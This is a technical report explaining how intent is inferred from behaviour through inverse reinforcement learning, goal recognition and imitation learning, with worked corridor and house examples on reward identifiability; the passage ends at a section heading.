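# Inferring what a person wants from behaviour: reward, goal or policy

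## Three things an observer can infer from behaviour

Intent inference is the problem of working out what a person wants done by watching what they do. For example, a robot that helps someone steer a mechanical arm has to guess which object on the table the person wants. Engineers also use intent inference when an objective is hard to write down and they would rather have a machine learn it from a person's example. The observer is a program that takes in a record of behaviour and returns a description of the intent, which another program can use to predict, copy or help the person.

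Researchers mostly describe what a person wants in one of three forms. A reward function scores states or actions, and the person is assumed to want a high total. A goal is a compact description of the task, such as a place to reach or an item to fetch. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) recovers a reward function, goal inference (also called goal recognition or plan recognition) recovers a goal, and imitation learning recovers a policy.

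The observer also has to decide how behaviour relates to intent. Most methods treat behaviour as an attempt, possibly a clumsy one, to do what the person wants. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating it only as a sign of what the person wants, and learning from labelled examples how to interpret it. This choice is independent of the choice of what to infer, since behaviour can be a sign of a reward, a goal or a policy.

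### States, policies, rewards and goals

Nearly all of this work borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the study of how a program can learn to act so as to collect reward. The basic object is a Markov decision process, which Schwarzer and colleagues write as $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, p, r, d_0, \gamma)$. A state in $\mathcal{S}$ describes the situation at one moment, and an action in $\mathcal{A}$ is something the person or machine can do there. The dynamics $p$ give the probability of each next state from the current state and action, and $d_0$ gives the probability of each starting state. The reward function $r$ attaches a number to each state and action, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The total over an episode is

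$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t).$$

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected $G$. Finding such a policy from known dynamics is called planning. If a program has to learn what its actions do by trying them, it is doing reinforcement learning.

A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states, with or without the actions. The person or simulated agent who produced it is the demonstrator. Schwarzer and colleagues study the harder case, in which the observer sees no actions and may see only part of each state.

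The tuple has no separate element for goals, and people use the term loosely. For Schwarzer and colleagues, a goal can be any representation of the task that determines the reward function or an optimal policy, such as a set of coordinates, a position on a list of tasks, or even the weights of a linear reward function. This definition is broad enough to blur the line between a goal and a reward, since a list of reward weights is more or less a reward function. The practical difference is that a goal is a small object that means nothing by itself. Anyone who uses the label "book" must already know which states count as getting the book.

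The last piece is the behaviour model, which maps what a person wants to what the person does. For rewards, it maps a reward function to a policy. Inferring a reward or a goal requires inverting this map, so methods that do this need a behaviour model, either assumed or learned. Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, doesn't need one, because it only learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the state.

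### Boltzmann rationality

The crudest behaviour model has the person always choosing the best action. It breaks on contact with data, because a single misstep gets probability zero under the true goal and rules that goal out for good. The usual repair is Boltzmann rationality, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its value:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

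Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly these values influence the person's choices. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best action. The model predicts that mistakes are rarer when they lose more reward, which roughly fits a lot of human error.

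*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) uses a version with no separate $\beta$ and with "soft" values, in which the value of a state is $V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp(Q(s,a))$. The soft $Q$ is computed as if the person will go on being noisy after the present step, whereas an ordinary $Q$ is computed as if they will then act perfectly. This version is the behaviour model of maximum causal entropy IRL, which *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

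### Two steps down a corridor

A corridor has seven cells, numbered 0 to 6 from left to right, with a cup in cell 0 and a book in cell 6. A person starts in cell 3, can step left or right, and walks two cells to the right, so the trajectory is 3, 4, 5. Each step has a reward of −1, and the walk ends at the wanted object. The observer considers two goals, cup and book, and gives them equal probability beforehand.

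The value of an action is then minus the number of steps the person will have taken on reaching the object, counting this one and assuming the shortest route afterwards. With $\beta = 1$ the Boltzmann formula gives these probabilities:

| Cell | Step | Value if the person wants the book | Probability | Value if the person wants the cup | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | right | −3 | 0.88 | −5 | 0.12 |
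| 3 | left | −5 | 0.12 | −3 | 0.88 |
| 4 | right | −2 | 0.88 | −6 | 0.12 |
| 4 | left | −4 | 0.12 | −4 | 0.88 |

In both cells a step to the right is 2 better than a step to the left for someone who wants the book, and 2 worse for someone who wants the cup. Each observed step therefore favours the book by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4. Two steps favour it by $e^4$, about 54.6, and Bayes' rule turns the even prior odds into

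$$P(\text{book} \mid 3,4,5) = \frac{e^4}{e^4 + 1} \approx 0.98.$$

This is a small example of goal inference, and the 0.98 depends heavily on what the observer assumed. Soft values lower it only slightly, to about 0.96, but with $\beta = 0.1$ the same two steps give the book a probability of only 0.60. The list of candidate goals matters even more. A person heading for a chair in cell 5 would have produced exactly this trajectory, and an observer with no chair on the list would still be 98% confident that the person wanted the book.

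An observer doing IRL tries to infer a reward function from the same record, but too many reward functions fit. A reward for reaching cell 6 fits, and so does a reward for reaching cell 5. A reward that is zero everywhere also fits, because it makes every action optimal, including walking right. Ng and Russell (2000) start from this ambiguity in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterising the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal before they propose any algorithm. The Boltzmann model helps somewhat. It gives the two steps a probability of 0.25 under the zero reward and 0.78 under the book reward, so the observer can at least rank those two rewards.

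Behavioural cloning is the easiest of the three. The observer, who in this case needs the actions as well as the states, fits a predictor to two training examples, "right" in cell 3 and "right" in cell 4. This requires no values, priors or $\beta$. The result is a rule to go right in cells 3 and 4. In the other cells, the output depends on how the predictor extrapolates, not on the person's behaviour.

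### What each answer can be turned into

Given a reward function and the environment's dynamics, planning produces a policy. A goal can be turned into a reward function by rewarding success, from which planning again produces a policy. A policy gives only actions, unless someone adds a model of behaviour and uses it to infer the reward or goal from the policy. Two of Ng and Russell's three algorithms do this. They take the entire policy as known, assume it is optimal, and look for a reward function that makes it so.

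The choice of reward for a goal can affect inference even when it doesn't change the best actions. "Fetch the book" could become a reward of −1 per step until the person reaches the book, or a single reward of 1 on arrival with a discount of $\gamma = 0.9$. Both send a planner to the book by the shortest route. But in cell 3, the values of right and left differ by 2 under the step reward and by only about 0.15 under the arrival reward. With the arrival reward and $\beta = 1$ in the Boltzmann formula, the same walk now supports the book with a probability below 0.6. Using the two rewards interchangeably for inference would at least require retuning $\beta$.

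Going from a reward to a goal also loses information about trade-offs. For example, a reward can specify that the book is worth walking ten steps for but not fifty. A machine that has inferred only the goal "book" will walk fifty steps to get it.

The differences show once the world changes. Suppose the cup and the book are swapped, so that the book is in cell 0, and a robot in cell 3 acts for the person. A robot that inferred the goal "book" makes a new plan and goes left. A robot running the clone still goes right, towards the cup. Now suppose the objects are back in their original places, but the robot is rewired so that the command "right" moves it left. The goal robot, given the new dynamics, issues "left" and reaches the book, while the clone issues "right" and moves away from it.

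The standard argument for inferring rewards rather than policies is that rewards transfer better to new conditions. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, call the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task." Schwarzer and colleagues argue that when the dynamics change, a machine can retrain its policy against an inferred reward, whereas an inferred policy stays wrong until someone collects new data. They add that an inferred goal may be no better than an inferred policy if the machine uses it only as an input to a policy trained under the old dynamics.

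However, a reward or a goal carries over to a new situation only if the observer expressed it in terms of what the person cared about. A reward for being in cell 6 explains the walk as well as a reward for reaching the book, but after the objects are swapped, the reward for cell 6 sends the robot right, to the cup, just as the clone does. A goal recorded as "cell 6" has the same defect. Goals recorded as positions are common; Schwarzer and colleagues use the goal's coordinates in their robot experiments. A single trajectory in a single layout is not enough to determine what the person cared about.

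### Enactment and indication

Everything so far has taken the walk to be an attempt to get something, a reading this report calls enactment. It requires the person to be trying, but not to be competent. Someone who wants the cup and wrongly believes it is in cell 6 walks right, which is sensible given that belief. Reddy and colleagues handle mistaken beliefs about the dynamics, that is, about the effects of actions. They first estimate a person's beliefs using tasks whose rewards they know, then use those beliefs to infer intent on new tasks. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) also recovers beliefs from behaviour, for simulated agents in a virtual-reality task about catching fireflies.

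Suppose the observer has records of 100 earlier people who started in cell 3 and walked two cells right, and knows what each of them wanted. Ninety wanted the cup. They may have gone to fetch a tray first, but the records don't include their reasons. An observer who only counts cases will conclude that the probability that the present walker wants the cup is about 0.9, compared with 0.02 under the enactment reading.

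The Boltzmann observer could in principle explain these records by adjusting the prior. If nearly everybody in the building wants the cup, then most people who walk right will still want the cup and be taking an odd route. But the two steps favour the book by 54.6 to 1, so to end at nine to one for the cup, the observer would need a prior of about 491 to 1 for the cup. Unless people in the building really do prefer the cup by that ratio, the behaviour model is wrong.

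Counting labels in this way treats the walk as an indication of intent, which is evidence about what the person wants, whether or not the walk is an attempt to get it. The contrast between indication and enactment comes from Schwarzer and colleagues, who see it as the central difference between their methods and earlier goal inference or imitation learning. In one of their test cases, a robot arm moves towards the place where an object should end up, without picking the object up. The arm cannot move the object this way, but its gesture is clear to an observer that has already seen such gestures paired with the tasks they stood for.

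This approach requires labels and assumes that the new person resembles the labelled ones. Schwarzer and colleagues explicitly assume that the kind of behaviour stays fixed between training and use, though nobody has to know or model what kind it is. If someone moves the tray in the corridor, the count of 90 in 100 is no longer any use. If someone swaps the cup and the book, the observer can't tell from the records whether people who want the cup walk to the right or walk away from the cup, because in every record doing one meant doing the other.

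Treating behaviour as an indication of what a person wants also changes what it means to infer a policy. The clone learned "go right" because the person went right. An observer with the labelled records could instead learn which action would serve people who walk this way. For most of them, that action in cell 3 is "left", towards the cup. The resulting policy describes what the person would want a helper to do, rather than what the person did.

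The distinction between enactment and indication sounds similar to an older one between "intended" and "keyhole" plan recognition, which Kautz (1991) adopts from Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1981) in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*. In intended recognition, the observer can assume that the person is deliberately acting to make their intentions clear, while in keyhole recognition the observer can't assume this, as when the person is paying them no attention. The older distinction concerns what the person is doing, whereas enactment and indication concern what the observer assumes, so the two divide cases differently. Pointing at an object is a case of intended recognition, but it can't sensibly be read as an attempt to move the object. The 90 people who wanted the cup were not signalling to anyone, which makes theirs a keyhole case, but the labels still make their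 walk a good indicator. Kautz's own theory covers keyhole recognition of correct plans, so it clearly falls under enactment.

### What researchers mean by "intent"

The meaning of "intent" varies between literatures. In robotics it usually means a goal or a reward function, and quite often just the object that the user is reaching for. Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, reason about the user's intended goal while the user and the robot share control, and they model the user's behaviour as goal-directed with adjustable rationality. Reddy and colleagues start from "goal or reward function" but then use the word more narrowly. When their system helps someone play a lander game, the intent is the state that the player wants to be in next, and at one point they also speak of "action intent", the action the person would have taken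 with perfect knowledge of the dynamics. Schwarzer and colleagues use the word broadly, as this report does, and treat a reward, a goal and a policy as three ways of making "what the person wants done" precise.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses "intention" in a different sense, defining it causally in terms of an agent's own beliefs. It also gives a behavioural definition that an observer can test by intervening on the environment and checking whether the agent adapts. Under certain assumptions the two definitions agree, and the observer does not need to know the agent's utility function (its scoring of outcomes). The behavioural definition could apply to a very broad range of systems, but according to the paper it is more fitting the better a system can be modelled as a rational agent.

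### Where the three approaches come from

Plan recognition is the oldest of the three. Schmidt and Sridharan (1977) used the name in *Plan Recognition Using a Hypothesize and Revise Paradigm*, and Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson (1978), in *The plan recognition problem*, presented BELIEVER, a psychological theory of how people understand the actions of others. In 1991 Kautz looked back on work from the 1970s and 1980s in story understanding, language and computer interfaces. Neural imitation goes back to Pomerleau's ALVINN (1988), a neural network for driving a land vehicle. IRL dates from Russell's 1998 conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and the algorithms Ng and Russell published two years later. Related work is older. Russell cites a 1978 econometric study by Sargent that estimates firms' demand for labour, and *An Invitation to Imitation*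 uses the earlier name "inverse optimal control". Researchers have since begun to combine these approaches. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, bring imitation learning into goal recognition. Schwarzer and colleagues first posted their paper in 2025, and the revised version in the 2026 volume of the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* covers rewards, goals and policies with one supervised method.

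## Theory of recovering a reward from behaviour

An observer usually cannot identify a person's reward function, even with unlimited records of the person's behaviour and exact knowledge of how the person turns wants into actions. Much of the theory of IRL is about what to do in this situation. This section assumes that the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the correct behaviour model, including the value of $\beta$ if the model has one.

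A small house with a hall, a kitchen and a study is enough to show most of the difficulties. From the hall, a person can go left into the kitchen or right into the study, and from either room they can only go back to the hall. They get a reward of 2 for each time step they spend in the study and nothing anywhere else, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.5. Someone who plans perfectly will always go right from the hall.

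### Ng and Russell's condition

Ng and Russell ask which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, so that it is a vector $R$ with one entry per state, and relabel the actions so that the policy takes action $a_1$ everywhere. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of next-state probabilities under action $a$. The value of following the policy satisfies $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$, which gives $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads to a better next state on average, that is, when $P_{a_1} V \geq P_a V$ in every state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gets this inequality from the Bellman equation. Substituting for $V$ gives the condition on the reward:

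$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\geq\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The reward enters linearly and the right-hand side is zero, so $R = 0$ satisfies the condition for every policy. Any constant reward also satisfies it. Multiplying a solution by a positive number gives another solution, and so does adding two solutions. In the house, the condition for "always go right" reduces to $R_{\text{study}} \geq R_{\text{kitchen}}$, and the hall can have any reward.

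To choose among the solutions, Ng and Russell look for the reward under which the demonstrated action beats the next-best action by as much as possible, summed over states. They cap the absolute value of each state's reward at $R_{\max}$ and subtract a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of these absolute values, which makes the search a linear programme. In the house, if $\lambda$ is below 0.5, the solution is $+R_{\max}$ for the study, $-R_{\max}$ for the kitchen and zero for the hall. If $\lambda$ is above 0.5, it is zero everywhere. The real person is indifferent to the kitchen, but the first solution gives it a reward as negative as the study's is positive, because that widens the gap between actions. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give the simplest form of the same ambiguity, in which an agent that moves from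 A to B may like B or dislike A.

Margin methods also face a practical objection, which Ziebart and colleagues raised in 2010. These methods require the demonstration to beat every alternative by a margin under a single reward, but real demonstrations are noisy and the observer's list of features always misses something the person cared about. Rawat and Rust (2026) recount this argument in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics.

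### Potential-based shaping

The zero reward is easy to dismiss as a degenerate case. There is a larger family of wrong answers that look perfectly respectable. Take any function $h$ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[h(s')] - h(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Ng, Harada and Russell described this transformation in 1999 as potential-based reward shaping, and $h$ is called the potential. Along any trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only $-h(s_0)$ in the expected total. Every plan from the same starting state therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best plan stays the best.

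In the house, let $h$ be 4 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere:

| Room and move | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, left | 0 | 2 |
| Hall, right | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen, back | 0 | −4 |
| Study, back | 2 | 2 |

The shaped reward adds 2 for stepping into the kitchen and subtracts 4 for leaving it. The subtraction comes one step later, so with $\gamma = 0.5$ it exactly cancels the addition. Under both rewards, going right is worth 4/3 and going left is worth 1/3. The optimal policy is the same, and a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$ goes right with probability 0.73 under either reward, so no amount of behaviour recorded in this house can distinguish the two rewards.

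Suppose the kitchen door is now locked, so that a step to the left leaves the person standing in the hall. Under the true reward, the best plan is still to go right. Under the shaped reward, each push at the locked door gives a reward of 2, and the person never incurs the penalty for leaving the kitchen. Pushing forever is worth 4, whereas visiting the study and then returning to push is worth only 2. A machine that learned the shaped reward from flawless data and planned flawlessly would therefore push at the locked door forever.

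### Matching performance without finding the reward

One response is to stop trying to find the true reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$. In driving, the features might record speed, lane and distance to the next car. The expected total reward of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ collects the expected discounted total of each feature. If a learner's feature totals are close to the demonstrator's totals $\mu_E$, its performance is close too:

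$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \;\leq\; \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\|.$$

This bound holds for every $w$, so the learner doesn't need to know the true one. Each round of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds weights under which the demonstrator beats all the learner's policies so far by the widest margin, then plans a new policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. The algorithm stops once the margin is small, when some mixture of the collected policies comes close to the demonstrator's feature totals. The weights from the last round may have little to do with what the person wanted.

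The guarantee covers only the environment in which the demonstrator acted, because feature totals depend on the dynamics. It also doesn't determine the learner's policy. Suppose the person goes right 73% of the time. One machine chooses once, going right forever with probability 0.73 and left forever otherwise. Another chooses afresh on each visit to the hall, with the same probabilities. Both have the same expected feature totals, but only the second behaves like the person.

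### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settle this by choosing, among all the distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrator's feature totals, the one with the greatest entropy. It is the distribution that commits itself least beyond what the records require. With deterministic dynamics and no discounting it has a simple form:

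$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f(\tau))}{\sum_{\tau'} \exp(\theta \cdot f(\tau'))}$$

Here $f(\tau)$ is the vector of feature totals along trajectory $\tau$, and the reward weights $\theta$ are the Lagrange multipliers of the matching constraints. Trajectories with the same total reward are equally likely, and a trajectory's probability increases exponentially with its total reward.

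The same weights maximise the likelihood of the records. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is

$$\nabla_\theta L = \mu_{\mathcal{D}} - \mathbb{E}_\theta[f],$$

the feature totals in the records minus those that the current weights predict. If the person visits the study more often than the model predicts, the weight on the study rises. When the gradient reaches zero the totals match, so fitting by likelihood and matching features are the same calculation, which is also where IRL meets the distribution-matching methods of imitation learning. Each update has a backward pass, which computes soft values and a policy from the current weights, and a forward pass, which computes how often that policy visits each state. In its classic form the method therefore needs known dynamics and a list of states short enough to enumerate. Guided cost learning, a later method, replaces the table with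 neural networks and the forward pass with sampled trajectories.

The 2008 formulation measures the entropy of whole trajectories. When the dynamics are random, this mixes the randomness in the person's choices with the randomness in the transitions, and Rawat and Rust note that this produces a bias towards risk. Maximum causal entropy IRL, from 2010, counts only the randomness in the choices, and its solution is the soft Boltzmann policy.

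In the house, suppose the features record which room the person is in and all three weights start at zero. The fit converges on weights of 1 for the study, −1 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall, while the true rewards are 2, 0 and 0. The method recovers the difference between the study and the kitchen exactly, because the choice frequencies in the hall depend on that difference, but the individual weights depend partly on their starting values. If somebody locked the study, a machine with the fitted weights would avoid the kitchen, which the person doesn't mind.

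### Bayesian IRL

Instead of picking one reward, an observer can keep all of them and weight each by its plausibility. Ramachandran and Amir did this in 2007 with a prior $P(r)$ over reward functions and a Boltzmann likelihood:

$$P(r \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; P(r) \prod_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a;r))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a';r))}$$

The posterior has no convenient formula, so they sample from it with a Markov chain that moves from one candidate reward to the next. The $Q^*$ values are ordinary ones, not soft ones. Rawat and Rust describe this as treating random choice as optimisation error.

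If a Boltzmann person uses ordinary values, routes with the same total reward can have different probabilities. Suppose three routes have equal reward, and two of them share their first step. The person chooses evenly at each fork, so the routes have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Maximum-entropy IRL gives each route a probability of 1/3, because soft values are higher for a first step that leaves more options. An observer who assumes one model when the person follows the other will misread the person's preferences.

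The Bayesian version represents ambiguity more explicitly but doesn't remove it. Rewards that differ only by shaping have the same likelihood, so their relative posterior probability depends only on the prior. Rawat and Rust report Ramachandran and Amir's result that Ng and Russell's maximum-margin answer is the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards that are zero in most places. An observer who maximises the margin is therefore in effect using that prior.

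### Dynamic discrete choice

Economists were working on this inverse problem before it was called IRL. In 1987 Rust published a model of Harold Zurcher, who decided when to replace the engines in a fleet of buses. Replacing an engine costs money now, and keeping the old one risks higher costs later, so Zurcher's decisions are evidence of how he weighed the two. Models of this kind are called dynamic discrete choice models.

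In these models, the person chooses without error the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$, where $\varepsilon(a)$ is a passing influence that they can see and the economist can't. If these influences are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly the soft Boltzmann policy, with $\beta$ equal to one over the scale of the influences. Ziebart and colleagues later derived the same formula from entropy, but the interpretation differs. A choice that a roboticist treats as noise may be a sensible response to something outside the data. An observer can't tell from choice records alone which interpretation is right, but recovers the same rewards either way as long as the formula holds.

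Economists also noticed early how to shortcut the calculation. The soft Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$ implies

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a'),$$

so observed choice frequencies give differences in value directly. Hotz and Miller used this in 1993 to estimate rewards without solving the planning problem again for every candidate.

Economists usually want the rewards so that they can predict behaviour under a policy that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust describe work by Gillingham and colleagues (2022) on Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that there is little history to extrapolate from. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what car owners want under the existing tax, then computed what they would do under other taxes. This is a transfer problem, like planning for the house with a locked door, which is why economists worry so much about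 which reward they have recovered.

### What unlimited data can settle

For a soft Boltzmann person with $\beta = 1$, there is a formula for every reward that fits. Choose any function $\nu$ of the state, and

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + \nu(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]$$

produces the observed policy $\pi$, with $\nu$ as its soft value function. Shehab and colleagues state the version for rewards that change over time. The observer is missing one number per state. A table of rewards has $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$ entries, and a policy has only $|\mathcal{S}|(|\mathcal{A}|-1)$ free probabilities, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. In the house there are four room-and-move pairs and one free probability (how often the person turns right), which leaves three unknowns for three rooms.

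A perfect planner's reward is harder to infer from behaviour. If someone always goes right, we learn only that the study is at least as good as the kitchen. If they go right 73% of the time, and the reward depends only on the room, we can infer that the study's reward is higher by exactly 2. Errors are informative because, in the model, their frequency depends on how much reward they lose. This inference requires knowing $\beta$; otherwise, the choices in one environment determine the reward at most up to scale.

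Skalse and colleagues (2022) turned such observations into a general method of comparison. For each source of data, they ask which changes to the reward leave the data the same. For each intended use of the reward, they ask which changes leave the result the same. Ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every change that leaves the data the same also leaves the result the same.

Planning in the same environment passes this test. A theorem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions (2025)* shows that, under the soft Boltzmann model with fixed dynamics and a fixed discount factor, any reward that fits the behaviour gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. The observer can therefore rank policies that the person never used. Evaluating policies under new dynamics or a new discount factor fails the test in general, as the locked door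 showed, and so does reading the reward table to find out what the person likes. However, Rawat and Rust cite results showing that some predictions about changed environments are the same for all the rewards that fit.

Restricting the form of the reward can also help. The shaped reward in the table distinguishes between left and right in the hall, so an observer who insists on one reward per room can reject it. Fu and colleagues (2018) proved for their method, adversarial IRL, that with deterministic dynamics and a reward that depends only on the state, the learned reward equals the true one up to a constant. Their proof also requires a condition on how the states connect, which the house doesn't meet. Adding 2 to the reward in the hall and subtracting 4 in both rooms leaves the behaviour the same, because the person alternates between the hall and a room and the changes cancel over every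 round trip. The changes would no longer always cancel if the person could stand still in the hall. According to Rawat and Rust, Kim and colleagues (2021) proved a related requirement for maximum-entropy IRL, that strong identifiability (roughly, recovery up to a constant) requires the graph of possible moves to be aperiodic, meaning that returns to a state aren't confined to multiples of some number of steps greater than one. The graph must also be "coverable", which roughly means that the agent can reach everything.

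The other way to learn more is to watch the same person in a different environment. Cao and colleagues (2021) proved that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can fix the reward up to a constant. In the house, though, two arrangements are never enough, because each supplies only one number, the share of right turns. Three are enough if both doors are open in the first, only the kitchen is locked in the second, and only the study is locked in the third. Comparing the first arrangement with the second rules out any potential that differs between the kitchen and the hall, and comparing the first with the third rules out any that differs between the study and the hall. Only a constant potential remains, which adds the same amount to every reward. Watching for longer with both doors open would not rule out either kind of potential.

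### Planning with the average reward

Often the person can be observed in only one environment, but the machine has to act in a new one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods by how they handle the many rewards that fit the observed behaviour. Some methods pick one of these rewards arbitrarily. Others choose the policy with the best worst-case result across all of them, which can be very cautious and hard to compute. Bayesian methods minimise the average loss, which is equivalent to planning with the average of the reward functions because expected total reward is linear in the reward function.

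Averaging over rewards requires a prior. Lazzati and Metelli show that the obvious one, which draws every entry of the reward table uniformly between −1 and 1, can make some policies more likely to be optimal than others before any data arrive. They construct priors that give all the relevant policies equal weight, and find that the average reward, or centroid, then has a simple formula. For a perfect planner, it is 1 for the demonstrated action in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there. For a person who chooses actions by a Boltzmann (soft) rule, it is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, up to rescaling.

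In the original environment, a policy that is optimal for the centroid is also optimal for the true reward. In a new one, the centroid mostly rewards the machine for repeating what the demonstrator did. Lazzati and Metelli tested this in a ten-by-ten grid where they reversed the direction of every arrow command, and the resulting policies closely resembled ones chosen to reproduce the demonstrator's pattern of states and actions. In the rewired corridor of the previous section, the centroid would reward the robot for issuing "right" in cells 3 and 4, although that command now takes it away from the book. This somewhat weakens the claim that rewards transfer better than policies, because an observer who knows only the demonstrations and averages over every reward that could explain them ends up with something close to imitation.

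Shehab and colleagues instead add knowledge about the reward's structure. For rewards that vary over time, they look for the one that fits the behaviour while changing the fewest times, and their algorithm finds it exactly in polynomial time. The result is reliable only to the extent that the person seldom changes what they want.

### IRL by classification and regression

The formula $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ also gives a cheap way to do IRL. It is the reward that fits when $\nu$ is zero everywhere, and finding it requires only behavioural cloning, which is an ordinary classification problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* starts there and then moves to whichever fitting reward satisfies an extra condition supplied by the user. The user names a reference distribution over actions, $\mu$, and states what the average reward under it is in each state,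 $g(s)$. A common choice in economics is to say that doing nothing has a reward of zero. The method then solves

$$Q(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) - g(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P,\; a' \sim \mu}[Q(s',a')]$$

by repeated regression, and returns $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s) Q(s,a') + g(s)$. Exactly one reward satisfies both the behaviour and the condition.

On simulated data with a known reward, the method was much more accurate than its predecessor, DeepPQR, which needs one reference action to appear often in the data. With 40 actions to choose from, DeepPQR's mean squared error rose above 4, while the new method's stayed below 0.5. The error bound gets worse as behaviour becomes closer to deterministic, because the logarithm of a tiny probability is hard to estimate from finite data. Similarly, a perfect planner's behaviour reveals little about its reward even with unlimited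 data.

The extra condition determines how well the recovered reward transfers. Suppose the user declares that stepping left and leaving either room both have a reward of zero. The method returns a reward of 1 for stepping right and zero for everything else. This fits the behaviour perfectly, but it rewards the step, whereas the person values being in the study. If the study were locked, a machine given this reward would push at the door indefinitely. If the user had declared a reward of 2 for being in the study, the method would have returned the true table, but the user would already have needed to know its most important entry.

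Behaviour in a single environment also cannot test the model of how the person chooses. Any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability is the soft Boltzmann policy for the reward $\log \pi$, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the person follows the Boltzmann model.

### Choosing where to watch

If different environments reveal different parts of a reward, an observer who can change the environment should choose the changes carefully. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that has a fixed set of possible dynamics and can request a batch of demonstrations under any of them. For instance, a robotics laboratory can easily change an object's friction or mass, but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration.

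The analysis assumes a reward linear in known features and a soft-optimal demonstrator with known $\beta$. Under given dynamics, some changes to the reward weights alter the demonstrator's behaviour and others, including shaping, don't. The second derivative of the soft-optimal value with respect to the weights measures how sensitive the behaviour is to a change in each direction. If it is zero in some direction, no number of demonstrations under those dynamics will determine the weights along it.

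The learner first cycles through all the available dynamics until its estimate is roughly right. After that, it always collects demonstrations under the dynamics that would add the most information where its estimate is least certain. The measure used to choose these dynamics also bounds the loss from planning under them with the current estimate, so the learner always chooses the dynamics for which its guarantee is weakest. Villin and colleagues prove that after $n$ rounds the worst loss over the set shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of how many dynamics the set contains. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines to learn an equally transferable reward.

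For dynamics outside the set, the same rate holds only up to a bias that more demonstrations cannot remove, because some parts of the reward may never have affected behaviour in any of the available environments. Villin and colleagues also extend the analysis to a learner that assumes the wrong $\beta$. The guarantees still hold, but with an additional error proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal under the assumed model. Choosing better environments does not remove this error.

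## Theory of inference when the person's rationality is unknown

In the previous section, three arrangements of doors were enough to determine a person's reward up to a constant, because the observer knew how the person turns rewards into actions. Without that knowledge, behaviour alone doesn't narrow down the reward at all, no matter how many houses the observer watches the person walk through.

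### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

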